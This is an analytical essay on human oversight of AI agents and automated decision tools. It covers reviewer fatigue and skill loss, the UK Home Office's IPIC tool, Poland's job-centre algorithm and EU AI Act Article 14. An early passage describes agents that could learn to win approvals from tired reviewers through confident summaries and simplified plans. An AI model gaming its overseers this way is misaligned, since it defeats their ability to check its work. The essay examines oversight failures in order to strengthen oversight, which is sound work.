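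Human oversight of agents rests on the premise that testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so a person has to judge its actions as it works. This person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. They have to follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations on a screen designed around the agent's way of working. They get tired of approving and fall back on shortcuts, while the agent does the work that used to keep their skills sharp. In 1983, Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as machines improve but still have to step in when something difficult goes wrong.

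The last part of the argument is that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to produce the confident summaries and simplified plans that tired reviewers let through. Such summaries and plans would make careful review rarer, and approvals would become an even worse guide to quality.

The evidence for overload and shortcuts is good. It includes the Dhanorkar interviews, although they aren't an outside check on the argument because Passi is an author of both papers. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is much weaker. Some of it comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays and weren't supervising an agent, and some is people's own reports that they find it hard to stay engaged.

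The interviews can't show a decline in skill, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once. The developers mostly described being unfamiliar with particular code, which one compared to reading someone else's handwriting. A programmer could have the same difficulty with a colleague's code without having lost any skill, and the developer who approved code in Go had no prior skill in the language. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 people worried that their understanding of their own codebase would erode, but the survey didn't test whether it had.

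Mitchell and colleagues also combine three processes that need different remedies. A tired reviewer recovers with rest. A reviewer who has stopped noticing prompts because they all look alike may notice them again if their appearance changes, as Vance and colleagues found with phone warnings. A reviewer who has forgotten how to program needs practice. Experiments support the claim that attention falls within a session or a week, but the claim that reviewers lose skill is a plausible extrapolation from other kinds of automation.

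Researchers could test this directly by following reviewers for several months and randomly assigning half of them to do some of the underlying work without AI each week. Both groups would then check work containing the same planted errors. If the reviewers who kept practising caught more, loss of skill would be part of the problem. If both groups declined equally, boredom or habit would be a better explanation.

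The training loop is also conditional, since it requires developers to reward approval without checking whether the approved work was good. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential and propose comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people reviewed. This would weaken the loop even if reviewers did get worse.

They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan with many steps. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that no screen can cure the fatigue of a long session or make up for a reviewer who doesn't understand the task. That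 reply is convincing even if their claim about skills turns out to be wrong.

Some of their remedies could work against each other. A prompt that asks "what evidence would change your mind?" may make a reviewer think, but it also adds to the work that tires them. Tracking how long people spend on each review could reveal that they have stopped reading, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may game the measure. A reviewer could, for example, leave the prompt open while doing something else. Scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and later audits look more promising, because they don't depend on the reviewer being alert during each review. Another sensible proposal is that whoever approves an action shouldn't benefit from it. Most users of coding agents don't meet this condition, because refusing an action delays their own work.

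### A Home Office tool that asks for reasons

The UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies written rules to immigration records and recommends next steps for officials to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

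The ICO, the UK's information regulator, recorded the Home Office's replies in its *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on a request for documents about the tool. The Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because staff still have to enter the action in a separate casework system. None of this contradicts Privacy International's description of the form. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not whether the form makes officials too ready to accept recommendations.

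The extra explanation makes rejecting more work within the tool, and Beck and colleagues' experiment on required corrections suggests that this would reduce rejections. But accepted actions also have to be entered in the separate casework system. If an explanation takes 2 minutes and that entry takes 5, rejecting is quicker overall. If a different official makes the entry, or staff regard it as part of their normal job, accepting is still easier. The effect of the time limits is also unclear. An unsure official might reject first because a rejection can be changed for longer, but the same rule also gives managers more time to have a rejection reversed than an acceptance.

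Privacy International argues that demanding targets and backlogs could lead officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. The Home Office has denied only that staff have targets for how many recommendations they accept or reject, so officials could still be under pressure to get through a certain number of cases.

The two sides also disagree about which decisions the tool affects. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which cases to deal with first, not whether to grant an application or bail. The regulator agreed with the Home Office that the training guide didn't show a wider use. Even if the Home Office is right, wrongly accepting a recommendation could draw immigration enforcement's attention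 to someone who should have been left alone.

An independent check of some recommendations that officials accepted would help show whether they rubber-stamp them. The Home Office says it reviews the tool every year by sampling data at random from a feature or rule. That can reveal a faulty rule, but it doesn't test whether an official would notice one. So the record supports a concern about the form's design but doesn't show that the design changed any decisions.

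### When reviewers have no real authority

In Poland's job centres, the main obstacle to oversight seems to have been the organization rather than the form. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019. It used data such as age, education and work history to sort unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much support they received. Advisors could change the category if they thought it was wrong.

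In practice, the advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A choice between three categories can carry up to about 1.6 bits of information, but it carried none where a manager had prohibited changes. Any count of overrides from such an office would reflect the manager's instructions, and the log would not show whether an advisor agreed with the algorithm's categories.

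The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses this case to show that reviewers may lack proper mechanisms for overriding a system. Most of the obstacles it lists are organizational, though. A clearer override button might have helped advisors who didn't know how to change a category, but not those whose managers wouldn't let them change it. Extra time would have helped only advisors who were free to use it.

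Reviewers sometimes lack even the formal authority to change a decision. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to TechDispatch, an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the group had neither formal nor real authority, so improving what it saw could not have made it an effective reviewer.

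TechDispatch is less convincing about a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. The tool rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation. The paper calls their frequent agreement with the tool a classic case of automation bias, but agreement alone doesn't show bias, because the officers may mostly have followed correct ratings.

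### What European rules ask of an interface

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system.

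The Article doesn't require a menu, a form or a text box. Two buttons and a stop control might be enough to give overseers the powers to disregard an output and interrupt the system. Reversing an output takes more, because a button can't recall an email that the recipient has already read. The requirements about understanding and interpretation concern what the screen shows, so a prompt that shows only a tool's name and a file name would probably fall short in a high-risk setting.

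Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to design for. A line of text warning that AI can make mistakes would be easy to add, but Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that it may not help much. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a provider that wanted to show oversight of its system was effective could still test reviewers with planted errors and report both their catch rate and false refusal rate.

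These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Writing code or reconciling invoices doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so most approval prompts in coding tools will remain outside Article 14 even after the duties take effect.

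The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper covers more systems, because it includes automated decisions that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI. It doesn't offer a legal interpretation, so organizations can't treat it as a statement of what Article 14 requires. Its practical standard is that oversight is meaningful only if decisions improve through the involvement of a person with proper training and enough authority to overrule the system.

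Its most useful addition is its advice on systems that only make recommendations. Where people rely heavily on such a system, it advises organizations to treat the system as if it made the decisions, and to set up effective oversight accordingly. An organization that followed this advice couldn't rely on the label "recommendations only" if its staff accepted nearly every recommendation. It would need to show that staff could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

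The paper also warns against assuming that a system will pass difficult cases to a person. In its example, software that assesses benefit claims should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with their declared income. Showing a confidence score wouldn't be enough if the software went ahead anyway.

The paper is more cautious about explanations than much official guidance. It lists the belief that transparency improves oversight as a flawed assumption, but still recommends making systems' decisions explainable. The two positions are compatible if the explanation gives the reviewer something to check, such as the income figure the software used.

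The paper also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system fails. An approval log can make it easy to blame the reviewer, since it attaches a name to every decision, however little time the person had. The paper therefore recommends that organizations give reviewers enough time and not use them as a fallback when the system fails. An employer can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. If a proper look at a student's answer takes two minutes, the 82 answers in Faas and colleagues' workshops need 2 hours and 44 minutes, and a reviewer who signs them off after 20 minutes can't have examined them all.
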